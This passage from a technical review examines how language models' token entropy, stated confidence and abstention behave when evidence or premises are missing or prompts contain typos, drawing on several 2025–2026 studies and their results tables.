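Removing all of the evidence can even raise a model's confidence. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that classify breast X-rays. MedGemma's confidence in its chosen answer rose from 57 with the real image to 95 when the image was blank or absent, while its confidence in the correct label fell to 10 or below. InternVL's confidence rose from 18.5 to 57.6 on uninformative images. Redundancy cannot explain these results, because a blank image contains no evidence about the patient. A confidence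 threshold between 57 and 95 would reject a typical MedGemma answer based on the real X-ray but accept a typical answer given when the image was blank or absent.

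## Questions with a missing premise

The experiments on passages, videos and images removed evidence but left the question intact. A question can also omit a fact needed to answer it, such as the speed in the train problem. Van Buuren leaves open whether entropy responds to other kinds of missing information as well as it does to truncated passages. There is little direct evidence on missing premises, because most studies record whether the model abstained but not its token probabilities.

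### A geometry question without its set-up

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest token-level example, a multiple-choice question given to a reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers). The question is how likely three points are to all lie closer to one another than the radius of a circle. It omits how the points are chosen and whether distance is measured in a straight line or along an arc.

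Gu and colleagues compared the original model with two versions trained on incomplete questions. One was trained with plain reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for abstaining on incomplete questions and answering complete ones correctly. The other was trained with Judge-Then-Solve, which also taught it to judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it.

| Version | Outcome | Tokens | Mean entropy (nats) | 90th percentile | Tokens above 1 nat |
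|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Answers | 384 | 0.261 | 0.877 | 8.3% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | Answers | 384 | 0.233 | 0.815 | 5.7% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | Abstains | 212 | 0.672 | 1.791 | 29.7% |

The first two versions assumed a standard set-up, fixed the radius and began calculating straight-line distances, with low entropy over most of the text. Gu and colleagues explain this by saying that the problem type is familiar. The model has probably seen many similar contest problems and fills in the missing premises from the usual version. In the mixture formula for a damaged prompt, nearly all the weight would be on one guess about the missing content. The explanation is plausible. It implies that entropy should be higher when the same kind of gap occurs in an unfamiliar problem, but the example doesn't test this.

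The means in the table are hard to compare because the three versions produced different kinds of text. A calculation has long stretches in which each step follows from the last, while an explanation of what is missing can be written in many ways. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that the lowest-entropy 60% of tokens in reasoning text contribute almost nothing to the total entropy. The mean therefore depends heavily on how often the text allows a choice of wording. Both solution attempts also have exactly 384 tokens, which suggests that the analysis covered only the beginning of each.

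The position of the high-entropy tokens is better evidence than the mean entropy. In the abstaining response, these tokens cluster on the words for the missing details: whether the points are uniformly distributed, whether they lie on the circle, and which distance applies. But a response that lists several omissions can begin with any of them, so some of the entropy may reflect the order of the list rather than uncertainty about the facts.

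### Training a model to judge before it solves

Judge-Then-Solve training has two stages. In the first, the model learns a response format from 1,091 examples written by a larger model, GPT-5.2. Each example identifies what the question provides and asks for, checks for anything missing, and then gives a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". It goes on to solve the question normally if the verdict is "answerable", and otherwise stops reasoning and abstains.

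The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each question, and the training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The score is

R = R_format + R_consistency + R_task + R_length

The format term is 1 if the response follows the required structure. The consistency term is 1 if the final answer matches the verdict, so a response that declares a question unanswerable and then answers it loses this term. The task term applies only when the response meets both conditions. It is 1 for abstaining on an incomplete question or answering a complete one correctly, −1 for abstaining on a complete question, and 0 otherwise. The length term applies only to failures and is at most 0.1 in either direction. It favours shorter responses when the model should have abstained, and longer ones when it failed to solve a complete problem.

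The training questions come from MIP, a dataset of mostly mathematical problems with and without a missing premise. Gu and colleagues trained two open reasoning models and tested them on other MIP questions and on four subsets of AbstentionBench, a larger collection that also covers medicine and history. The table shows the results on incomplete questions, in percent. "Detected" means the reasoning mentions the gap, and the last column is the share of detected gaps that led the model to abstain. The prompted version had no extra training, only an instruction to check for missing information first.

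| Model | Version | Detected | Abstained | Abstained once detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Original | 45.3 | 18.6 | 41.1 |
| | Prompted | 56.5 | 52.7 | 93.3 |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7 | 52.7 | 81.4 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Original | 52.9 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| | Prompted | 72.8 | 65.8 | 90.4 |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4 | 63.6 | 91.7 |
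| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 99.3 |

The original models mentioned the gap in about half of the cases, and in most of those they answered anyway. The final column is near-perfect after Judge-Then-Solve training, but the format itself requires a response to stop after an "unanswerable" verdict, so the abstention rate is more informative. That rate rose by 70 points for DeepSeek and 51 for Qwen, but the trained Qwen model detected no more gaps than the prompted one and still missed more than a quarter of them.

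Training also made the models less useful on complete questions. DeepSeek went from answering all of them to answering 92.4%, and its correct rate fell from 91.8% to 86.8%. The correct rate appears to cover only the questions a model answered, since one intermediate version of Qwen has a higher correct rate (89.0%) than answer rate (76.8%). If so, DeepSeek solved about 80% of all complete questions after training, and Qwen's share fell from 97.5% to about 88%. If an unsupported answer is as harmful as the loss of a correct one, the training helps overall only when about 15% or more of the questions are incomplete. In medicine, where an unsupported answer can be much more harmful, that threshold would be lower.

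### Entropy across the benchmarks

Gu and colleagues also measured mean entropy over all the tokens generated for the incomplete questions in both benchmarks, pooled together. It was 0.359 nats for the original model, 0.389 after plain reinforcement learning and 0.625 after Judge-Then-Solve training. The original model's mean was 0.404 on AbstentionBench and 0.283 on MIP, compared with 0.844 and 0.453 after Judge-Then-Solve training. The large rise on the geometry question after Judge-Then-Solve training is therefore typical, but the fall after plain reinforcement learning is not, since entropy rose slightly across the benchmarks.

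Gu and colleagues interpret the rise as uncertainty that the trained model preserves and then uses to abstain. However, plain reinforcement learning roughly tripled the abstention rate of both models while raising mean entropy by only 0.03 nats, which counts against this interpretation. Abstaining much more often evidently doesn't require much higher average entropy, so much of the larger rise may come from the audit format and from imitating text that another model wrote.

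The direction of the change also depends on whether entropy is averaged per token or summed over the response. Responses to incomplete questions had about 2,600 to 2,800 tokens in the original models and about 345 after Judge-Then-Solve training. If the per-token means cover whole responses, total entropy fell from over 900 nats per response to about 215, even though the mean rose. The comparison also lacks a control, which would be the entropy of the same models on complete questions. If mean entropy also rises to about 0.6 on those questions, the increase reflects the new style of response and does not indicate a missing premise.

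On complete problems, falling entropy tends to indicate a correct answer. *ERR+* (2026) found that on competition mathematics, entropy falls more sharply in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, and it bases a training reward on this pattern. When a premise is missing, a model can commit just as decisively to a set-up that isn't in the question. If the training data contained incomplete questions, rewarding decisiveness could encourage the model to fill in missing premises.

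### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) has 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones that show whether a model abstains too readily. The questions fall into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective matters, underspecified context and underspecified intent. An example of underspecified context is an owner asking how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight.

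Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in existing mathematics and science problems. This removes more than one premise and can leave it unclear what the question is about. Because the gap is so large, the results do not show how well a model would detect a smaller one.

The study covered 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 in three sizes. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. Underspecified questions were difficult even for the best models, and larger Llama models abstained only slightly more often than smaller ones. Instruction tuning and similar post-training generally improved recall but did little for underspecified context.

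Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, with the ordinary models they were built on, and found an average drop in abstention of 24%. Allowing more tokens for reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally lowered abstention further. The reasoning often contained expressions of doubt before the model gave a definite answer, and Gu and colleagues later observed a similar pattern.

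One likely cause is the reward. If every training problem has an answer and only correct answers earn a reward, guessing is never worse than abstaining. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by training the same starting model in different ways and scoring how usefully each version responded to 274 problems with missing premises. Training that rewarded only correct answers to complete problems cut the score of Qwen3-8B from 22.8 to 8.7 and that of Qwen3-14B from 29.2 to 5.3.

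The models in AbstentionBench are now old, and the automatic judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The 24% drop is too large to attribute to the judge alone unless its errors favoured ordinary models, but it was measured on only two pairs of models. Kirichenko and colleagues did not measure entropy, so the models could have had either high or low entropy when they failed to abstain.

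### Doubt about whether to answer

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models did not simply become certain when a premise was missing, but showed many signs of doubt before the final answer. They gave five open reasoning models 1,000 unanswerable mathematics problems, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. When the models did not correctly abstain, they either invented the missing information, such as a handling charge of $9.99, or reasoned in circles until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

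Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. The models could correctly answer "I don't know" in more than half of the circular attempts and in a notable share of those that went on to an invented answer. They could also explain what was wrong with many of the questions, but the prompt for these explanations asked why the question was unanswerable, which revealed that it was. A correct explanation therefore shows only that a model could find the flaw when told to look for one.

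They then trained linear probes on the models' internal activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Accuracy rose during the reasoning and exceeded 0.8 by the end for most models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This is good evidence that the activations carry information about answerability, but it does not establish that this information is absent from the output. By the end, the reasoning may contain an explicit remark that something is missing, and the probe could be responding to that text.

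Liu and colleagues calculated confidence in the phrase "I don't know" from the token probabilities at the points where they interrupted the model. It was lower in both kinds of failed attempt than in successful abstentions. They conclude that the models often recognise the problem but lack the confidence to act on it. The comparison is partly circular, since a model that gives abstention a lower probability will abstain less often. It also does not measure confidence in the invented answer, which could have been high or low.

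The finding still complicates the claim that models are simply certain, because there are two uncertainties to consider. One is whether the model will answer at all, and the other is which answer it will give if it does. Let D be the choice between answering and abstaining, and treat all abstentions as the same response. The entropy of the final response is then

H(response) = H(D) + P(answers) × H(answer | answers)

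Suppose a model abstains in 40% of runs and answers 6 in the rest. The first term is then 0.67 nats and the second is zero. Token entropy at the final "6" would be almost zero, but repeated sampling would show the uncertainty because some runs would end in abstention.

Liu and colleagues monitored the activations for the internal signal that a question was unanswerable and, when it appeared, encouraged the model to abstain. On their main dataset, this raised abstention from 16.9% to 60.9% for the weakest model and from 54.2% to 78.2% for the strongest. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by less than three percentage points for every model.

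### Clinical questions without a correct option

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tests a related failure on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The researchers replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked five models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 1. They measured this stated confidence, not entropy, and classed wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.8 as "unsafe".

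| Model | Abstained | Mean stated confidence | Mean token probability | Unsafe, option removed | Unsafe, option present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.863 | 0.883 | 42.8% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 0.871 | 0.913 | 42.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.691 | Not available | 18.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 0.970 | 0.280 | 82.8% | 22.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 0.998 | 0.657 | 76.0% | 49.8% |

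GPT-5 abstained less often than GPT-4o, but its stated confidence in wrong answers was much lower. About 23% of its wrong answers had a stated confidence above 0.8, compared with 69% for GPT-4o and nearly all for Mistral. Withholding answers with a stated confidence below 0.8 would therefore have blocked most of GPT-5's errors but almost none of Mistral's.

The fourth column shows why stated confidence cannot replace entropy. It gives the probability of the chosen option's letter, rescaled over the four options. At least one option must have a probability of 0.25 or more, so Llama's average of 0.280 implies a nearly even spread and an entropy close to the maximum. Llama reported a confidence of 0.970 for the same choices. At face value, these figures mean that entropy would have flagged answers to which Llama gave high stated confidence. But the study gives no token probabilities for the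 questions with the correct option present, so Llama's may have been just as evenly spread there. An error in locating the answer token could also have produced the 0.280 average. For GPT-4o, token probability and stated confidence were both high.

Llama's results are also inconsistent, because its unsafe rate is 82.8% but it reportedly chose a wrong option on only 79.8% of questions. Its abstentions and wrong options together cover 95.4% of the questions. The remaining 4.6% may be invalid responses that one calculation counted as errors and the other left out.

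A larger problem is that removing an option leaves the clinical description of the patient or disease complete. A model that has learned the answer can detect that it is missing from the list, so "none of the above" would be a better reply than "insufficient information", which is not strictly true. In a separate test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept all the options and added warnings that the details might be incomplete or ambiguous, which also removed no information. Accuracy hardly changed, so it is reasonable that confidence hardly changed, although they treat the stable confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

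In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) avoided the wording problem by letting models abstain if no option was appropriate. Premature closure is a medical term for settling on a diagnosis before there is enough information. They removed the correct option from 250 questions in MedQA, which is drawn from US licensing exams, and 245 in AfriMed-QA, and left a similar number intact. The five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, still chose a wrong option on 55% to 81% of the altered MedQA questions and 53% to 82% of those from AfriMed-QA. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so least often and Claude Opus 4.7 most often. The awkward abstention option in the other study therefore cannot fully explain why models choose wrong options instead of abstaining.

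A prompt that encouraged abstention under uncertainty lowered the average from about 70% to 48% on both datasets. Four of the models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on intact questions. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on MedQA, but lost more accuracy. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, by Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, uses a similar design with an explicit "I abstain" option and finds that models almost never choose it under medical uncertainty.

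Handler and colleagues also tested questions that really did lack information. On HealthBench, a set of patient and clinician conversations, models directly answered 73% to 96% of the low-risk questions for which physicians wanted more context, compared with 5% to 36% of urgent questions with missing context. The models seem to respond more to signs of danger than to missing information. These figures don't measure the models' confidence, and language models did the scoring. Early results from Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?*, suggest that models abstain more when uncertainty estimates are higher.

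Models also abstain on some questions they could answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) added an "Unknown" option to answerable true-or-false logic questions, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect. When the researchers removed the option and repeated the questions the models had abstained on, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so 66% is what one would expect if the models could solve about a third of these questions and guessed the rest. Much of the abstention may therefore have been justified, although Ling and colleagues take the result as proof that the models could answer. On intact MedQA questions, models chose "Unknown" at most 2.5% of the time, which suggests that abstentions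 on the altered medical questions were mostly a response to the missing answer.

### Harmless defaults and invented premises

Filling in a missing premise is often helpful, because people leave premises out all the time. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) gives the example of advice to take an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain. The link between rain and umbrellas is left out, but nobody needs to ask for it, and a model that demanded every unstated premise would be useless.

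The geometry question is a good test of this objection because its familiar version has a definite answer. In that version, three points are placed independently and uniformly on the circle. The straight-line distance between two of them is less than the radius when they are less than a sixth of the circle apart. The probability that all three fit within a fraction a of the circle is 3a², for any a up to one half, so the answer is 3/36, or about 0.083. Measuring distance along the arc changes a to 1/(2π) and the answer to about 0.076. Choosing points from inside the circle matters much more. For a single pair, the chance of being closer than the radius rises from 0.33 to 0.59. Straight-line distance is therefore a fairly safe default, since most people mean it and the alternative changes little. Assuming the points lie on the circle is a real guess, though the answer options might support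 it.

A model risks little by filling a gap with a convention that nearly every reader shares, but facts about a particular dog, patient or purchase have to come from the user. Dogs have no usual weight, and at 5 mg per kilogram the dose is 25 mg for a 5 kg dog and 200 mg for a 40 kg one. The handling charge also has to come from the user, even though the invented $9.99 looks like an ordinary amount.

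Suppose the default matches what the user meant with probability q, a wrong answer costs L and a clarifying question costs c. Silently using the default is then better than asking when

(1 − q)L < c

This assumes that a mismatch leads to a wrong answer. If every plausible value gives the same answer, as when the question is whether the train journey takes more than an hour, the default is harmless even when q is low. One can check this by putting several plausible values into the question and seeing whether the answer changes. Entropy on the original question cannot replace this check, because it can be near zero for both a harmless default and an invented premise.

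A wrong assumption does less harm if the model states it, because the user can correct it. Gu and colleagues describe a problem in which Jenny gives away a third and a quarter of a pizza and eats two slices, but the number of slices is missing. With n slices, 5n/12 − 2 remain. "Three, if the pizza had 12 slices" is more useful than a refusal, and 12 is a reasonable guess because it is the smallest number for which both shares are whole slices.

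Researchers disagree about how to score such answers. Tong and colleagues give a reward of 1.0 for asking for the missing premise, 0.6 for giving a formula in terms of it, 0.3 for abstaining, −0.3 for stating an assumption and −1.0 for making one without saying so. On this scale, the answer about 12 slices scores lower than a bare refusal. That ranking is sensible for the dog's dose but too strict for straight-line distance. Gu and colleagues instructed their training judge to treat a formula with variables as a failure to abstain, so their method penalises a response that Tong and colleagues reward. Kirichenko and colleagues count partial answers and caveats as abstention.

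Failure rates on incomplete questions count both answers that invent missing facts and answers that many users would welcome. In one case from Handler and colleagues, a patient described recurrent hand tremors, and Grok 3 listed possible causes and interim advice before recommending follow-up care. The researchers present this as premature closure, and the response met few of the physicians' criteria. But a model can list possible causes without assuming any particular fact about the patient, whereas it has to assume a weight to calculate a dose for a dog of unknown weight.

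## Maths problems with garbled spelling

A misspelled premise, unlike a missing one, is often still legible. Most readers would easily understand "a trian covers 180 kilometres at 60 km/h", and the answer is still three hours. But random typing errors can also change the problem itself without making anything in the prompt look wrong. If the first two digits of 180 are swapped, the distance becomes 810 kilometres and the answer becomes thirteen and a half hours.

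### The cost in accuracy

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured how much such errors reduce accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They altered one character in each of 10% of the words, replacing it with one from a neighbouring key or swapping it with the character beside it. For comparison, they also added spoken fillers such as "um" without changing any words. The table gives accuracy in percent.

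| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped characters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.7 | 27.6 | 20.1 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 70.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 72.9 | 58.6 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 70.6 | 56.9 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 81 | 67 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 97 | 93 | 82 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 96 | 87 | 73 | Not tested |

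Swapping characters lowered the accuracy of every model, including GPT-5.4 (an OpenAI model that predates the GPT-6 family), by at least 15 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage. With only 100 problems per condition, the gap between 82% and 73% could be due to chance, but reasoning clearly did not remove the problem. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated typing errors on the keyboard layouts of several languages and found that both small and large models lost accuracy, and that instruction tuning may make models more vulnerable.

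The effect of garbling depends heavily on which characters change. Among problems that a model had solved in their clean form, it got 77% wrong when a character swap affected a numeral and 33% wrong when it didn't. Zhu and colleagues then used problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when they garbled the relevant text and by 2.5 points when they garbled the same amount of irrelevant text. Muhamath found a similar pattern in images, where grey rectangles lowered accuracy only when they covered the relevant object.

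Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to how misspelled words are split into tokens. A misspelled word no longer matches a familiar token, so the software splits it into unusual fragments, which then attract a large share of the model's attention. To test whether the longer prompt was the cause instead, they padded clean problems with neutral words to the same length. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% on the padded problems and 64.2% on those with neighbouring-key errors, but with 500 problems this difference is too small to show whether length was the cause. Swapped characters lowered accuracy by only about one point in this comparison, against 28 in the main experiment, so the two runs almost certainly did not apply the same damage.

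### Confidence in a diffusion model

A loss of accuracy does less harm if the model's confidence falls too. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) measured both in *Unsure but Certain*, mostly on LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with a block of masked positions and predicts a token for every position at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest probability, uses them to predict the remaining positions again, and repeats this until none are masked.

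The experiments used four kinds of noise in the prompts: swapped neighbouring characters, wrong-key typos, inserted characters and deleted words. The first three are garbling, and the last is removal. The main results come from 400 GSM8K problems with swapped characters at a severity setting of 0.15.

The confidence score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

c = (κ₁ × κ₂ × … × κₙ)^(1/n)

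where κᵢ is the probability of token i at the step when the model committed to it and n is the number of tokens in the answer. This is a form of token confidence. Swapping characters lowered LLaDA's accuracy from 0.560 to 0.373, but its average confidence only from 0.988 to 0.982. The calibration error rose from 0.428 to 0.610, which is simply the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

The small change in confidence is partly due to the geometric mean. In an answer of 100 tokens, if the mean fell from 0.988 to 0.982, the probability of the whole sequence would fall by almost half, from about 0.30 to about 0.16. The geometric mean also dilutes the effect of a few uncertain tokens, as averaging does with entropy.

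The ranking results don't depend on the scale. The AUROC fell from 0.666 to 0.575 (95% interval 0.517 to 0.633). On the noisy prompts, LLaDA's average confidence was only 0.0022 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

Predictive entropy did no better. Yadav and colleagues compared ten signals that take little compute to get from a single answer, including token confidence, entropy, answer length and a score for how noisy the prompt looked. None had an AUROC above 0.590. Mean token entropy reached 0.584. The highest entropy at any token reached only 0.503, which is chance level, so looking for the single most uncertain token did not solve the problem of dilution here.

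Altered numerals do not seem to explain the poor ranking. In the 46% of noisy prompts where every numeral was unchanged, the AUROC of confidence was 0.550, compared with 0.564 on the rest. (A note on limitations in the same paper states that the noise leaves numerals intact, which this check contradicts.) Altered numerals do make accuracy harder to interpret, because a model given 84 instead of 48 can correctly solve the problem it received and still be marked wrong.

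The AUROC also declines less regularly than the main result suggests. With swaps at severities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 it was 0.627, 0.614 and 0.575, but at 0.30 it was 0.671, as high as on clean prompts. It was 0.613 with wrong keys and 0.652 with inserted characters. Yadav and colleagues also split the noisy prompts between fitting and testing in 25 different ways, and the average AUROC was 0.589. Token confidence is evidently a weak signal on garbled maths problems, but 0.575 is near the bottom of the range of results.

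Yadav and colleagues tested LLaDA on prompts with real misspellings, but the results are hard to interpret. They replaced about 16% of the words with misspellings from Wikipedia's list of common errors, which contains no numerals. LLaDA's confidence had an AUROC of 0.633, and its accuracy was 76.5%, 20 percentage points higher than on clean prompts in the main experiment. The misspellings are very unlikely to have helped that much, so something else probably differed between the runs, perhaps the maximum answer length.

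### Left-to-right models under the same noise

Yadav and colleagues ran the same prompts on a second diffusion model, DREAM 7B, and on two ordinary left-to-right models, LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.95.

| Model | Type | AUROC, clean | AUROC, noisy | Confident errors, clean | Confident errors, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
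| LLaMA 3 8B | Left to right | 0.741 | 0.628 | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Left to right | 0.624 | 0.612 | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 0.666 | 0.575 | 100% | 99.2% |
| DREAM 7B | Diffusion | 0.565 | 0.540 | 77.8% | 18.0% |

Noise reduced ranking quality by about 0.06 on average for both diffusion and left-to-right models, so the table does not support Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that diffusion models lose more. LLaMA lost the most, at 0.113, and Qwen the least, at 0.012. The left-to-right models ranked answers better on noisy prompts, by about 0.06 on average, but they had a similar lead on clean ones. Among the individual pairs, only LLaMA's lead over DREAM on noisy prompts was large enough to rule out chance.

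The difference in confident errors looks much larger, but Yadav and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into it. A diffusion model records each probability when that position is the most certain of those still masked, which pushes its scores towards the top of the scale. Nearly all of LLaDA's answers, right or wrong, therefore pass a fixed cut-off of 0.95. Not all diffusion models stay near maximum confidence under noise. Noise cut DREAM's share of confident errors from 77.8% to 18.0%, although its ranking of right answers above wrong ones stayed close to chance.

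The 2.2% figure understates LLaMA's overconfidence. In a follow-up test on the noisy prompts, its mean confidence was 0.887 on wrong answers and 0.901 on right ones. LLaMA solved only 31.5% of these problems, so its calibration error was 0.576, close to LLaDA's 0.610. A cut-off at 0.95 hides this overconfidence because most of LLaMA's scores, for both right and wrong answers, lie just below it.

### Rescaling confidence and detecting noise

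Temperature scaling is the standard repair for overconfidence. In its simplest form, it converts a confidence c to

c′ = σ(logit(c) / T)

where logit(c) = log(c / (1 − c)), σ is the function that reverses it, and T is a temperature chosen on labelled examples. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. At a temperature of 10, for example, scores of 0.99 and 0.98 become 0.61 and 0.60.

On LLaDA's noisy prompts, scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.610 to 0.133 and the share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.95 from 99.2% to 0.4%. The AUROC remained 0.575 because the formula applies the same increasing function to every answer's confidence, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A system that delivers only the most confident half of its answers therefore delivers the same ones with or without scaling, and 42.5% of them are right.

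The improvement in calibration is also less useful than it sounds, because the fitted temperature reached the highest value the search allowed and made the scores almost identical. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have produced a calibration error of 0.128 at this accuracy, slightly lower than the error of the scaled scores. On clean prompts, temperature scaling worked as intended. It cut the error from 0.410 to 0.015, and with an AUROC of 0.663, the scores still separated correct from incorrect answers somewhat, so a threshold could be of some use.

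Applying a temperature to every token's distribution before averaging can change the order of answers, because it affects some answers more than others. This is a different procedure, and the new order is not guaranteed to be better.

A linear probe on LLaDA's hidden states (its internal activations) separated clean from noisy prompts with an AUROC of 0.996. As a confidence score for LLaDA's answers, the probe had an AUROC of only 0.533, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Every prompt in the test set is noisy, so detecting noise does not help distinguish the 37% that LLaDA solved from the rest. The probe's scores had a calibration error of 0.012, the lowest of any method tested, but giving every answer a score close to 0.37 would also produce a low calibration error.

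Even on a mixture of clean and noisy prompts, detecting noise would not help much in telling right answers from wrong ones. LLaDA's accuracy is 0.560 on clean prompts and 0.373 on noisy ones, so with equal numbers of each, a perfect noise detector would have an AUROC of about 0.59 for predicting correctness. The detector would be more useful for deciding when to ask the user to check the prompt.

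Yadav and colleagues give a more general reason for the failure. They argue that a score based on the prompt is nearly the same for every possible answer, so a useful signal has to come from the answer. This would matter when choosing between several answers to one question, but AUROC here compares answers to different questions, and a score based on the prompt can rank those questions by difficulty. Their own tests include a counterexample, in which they trained a probe on the hidden states of the prompt alone to predict whether the answer would be right. It reached 0.647, higher than token confidence or entropy.

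### Reading the hidden states and sampling again

The same approach works better when the probe can also use the answer. Yadav and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the answer's tokens and fitted a logistic regression to predict correctness:

r = σ(u · h̄ + b)

Here h̄ is the average hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, and u and b are the fitted weights and offset. They call this the latent correctness readout. It doesn't change the language model or generate extra text, but fitting it requires labelled answers. The table compares it with other signals for LLaDA on the noisy problems.

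| Signal | Extra answers generated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy | 0 | 0.503 |
| Token confidence | 0 | 0.575 |
| Mean token entropy | 0 | 0.584 |
| Hidden-state readout | 0 | 0.665 |
| Agreement with further answers | 1 | 0.711 |
| Agreement with further answers | 3 | 0.799 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.791 |
| Agreement with further answers | 10 | 0.842 |

The 0.665 figure comes from a readout fitted on 200 noisy prompts. Adding clean prompts to the fitting data raised it to 0.720, while the prompt-only probe reached 0.647 with the same data. The hidden states therefore contain some information about correctness that appears only once the model has written an answer. The readout also raised LLaMA's AUROC from 0.628 to 0.721, so this kind of unused information is not limited to diffusion models.

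The practical gain is modest. If a system delivers only half of LLaDA's answers, 50.5% of those are right when it selects them by the readout, compared with 42.5% when it selects them by token confidence.

The readout is also fragile. Over four random draws of the noise, it raised the AUROC on GSM8K by 0.073 on average, but lowered it by 0.037 in one draw. A readout fitted on GSM8K worked on prompts with wrong-key typos and inserted characters, but gained almost nothing on ARC's school science questions until Yadav and colleagues refitted it on ARC data. It helped on five of eleven question sets. It did not help on the other six, and it did clear harm on one of them, a set of pronoun puzzles called WinoGrande. Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA probes also transferred poorly.

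Yadav and colleagues also tested whether the direction the readout found affects the model. Shifting LLaDA's hidden states towards "correct" along this direction slightly lowered the probability of the answer it had already written, whether right or wrong, and did not raise the probability of the right answer. Applying the same shift while LLaDA wrote new answers did not change its accuracy. The readout can help a system decide which answers to withhold, but shifting the hidden states along this direction does not correct them.

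Sampling more answers from the same model works much better than the readout. Agreement with just one further answer scores 0.711, which already beats the readout, and agreement with ten reaches 0.842. Adding the readout to a single further answer raises the score from 0.711 to 0.754, but with three or more the readout adds nothing. Each extra answer requires a complete run of the model.

Agreement probably beats semantic entropy because it tests the specific answer the system is about to give. Suppose LLaDA first answers 12 and then answers 15 in all ten further runs. The ten samples have a semantic entropy of zero, which counts as high confidence, but none agrees with 12.

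The samples also show that the token probabilities are a poor guide to the whole answer. Calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If the agreement score is simply the share of reruns that matched the original answer, its calibration error of 0.117 therefore means that at most about 49% of them matched. LLaDA thus gave its tokens an average confidence of 0.98 while at least half of its reruns ended in a different answer. Each token was nearly certain only given the text already in place, as can happen when a left-to-right model writes out its reasoning.

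### Does the model repair the prompt?

Yadav and colleagues suggest that the confident errors arise because the model turns the garbled prompt into a coherent problem and solves that, so its confidence reflects how coherent the solution is. If the repair is wrong, the answer is wrong too, but the solution shows no sign of uncertainty. This would be filling in applied to misspelled text, with the model placing nearly all the probability on one guess about the original.

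In a test of this idea, each model rewrote the garbled prompts it had answered wrongly as clean problems, then tried to solve them. LLaDA's rewritten problems contained 73.8% of the original numerals and LLaMA's 68.7%. The new answer was correct for 23.3% of LLaDA's errors and repeated the original wrong answer for 27.2%. LLaMA's figures were almost the same, at 22.6% and 26.9%, but cover only the third of its errors that had a confidence of at least 0.9.

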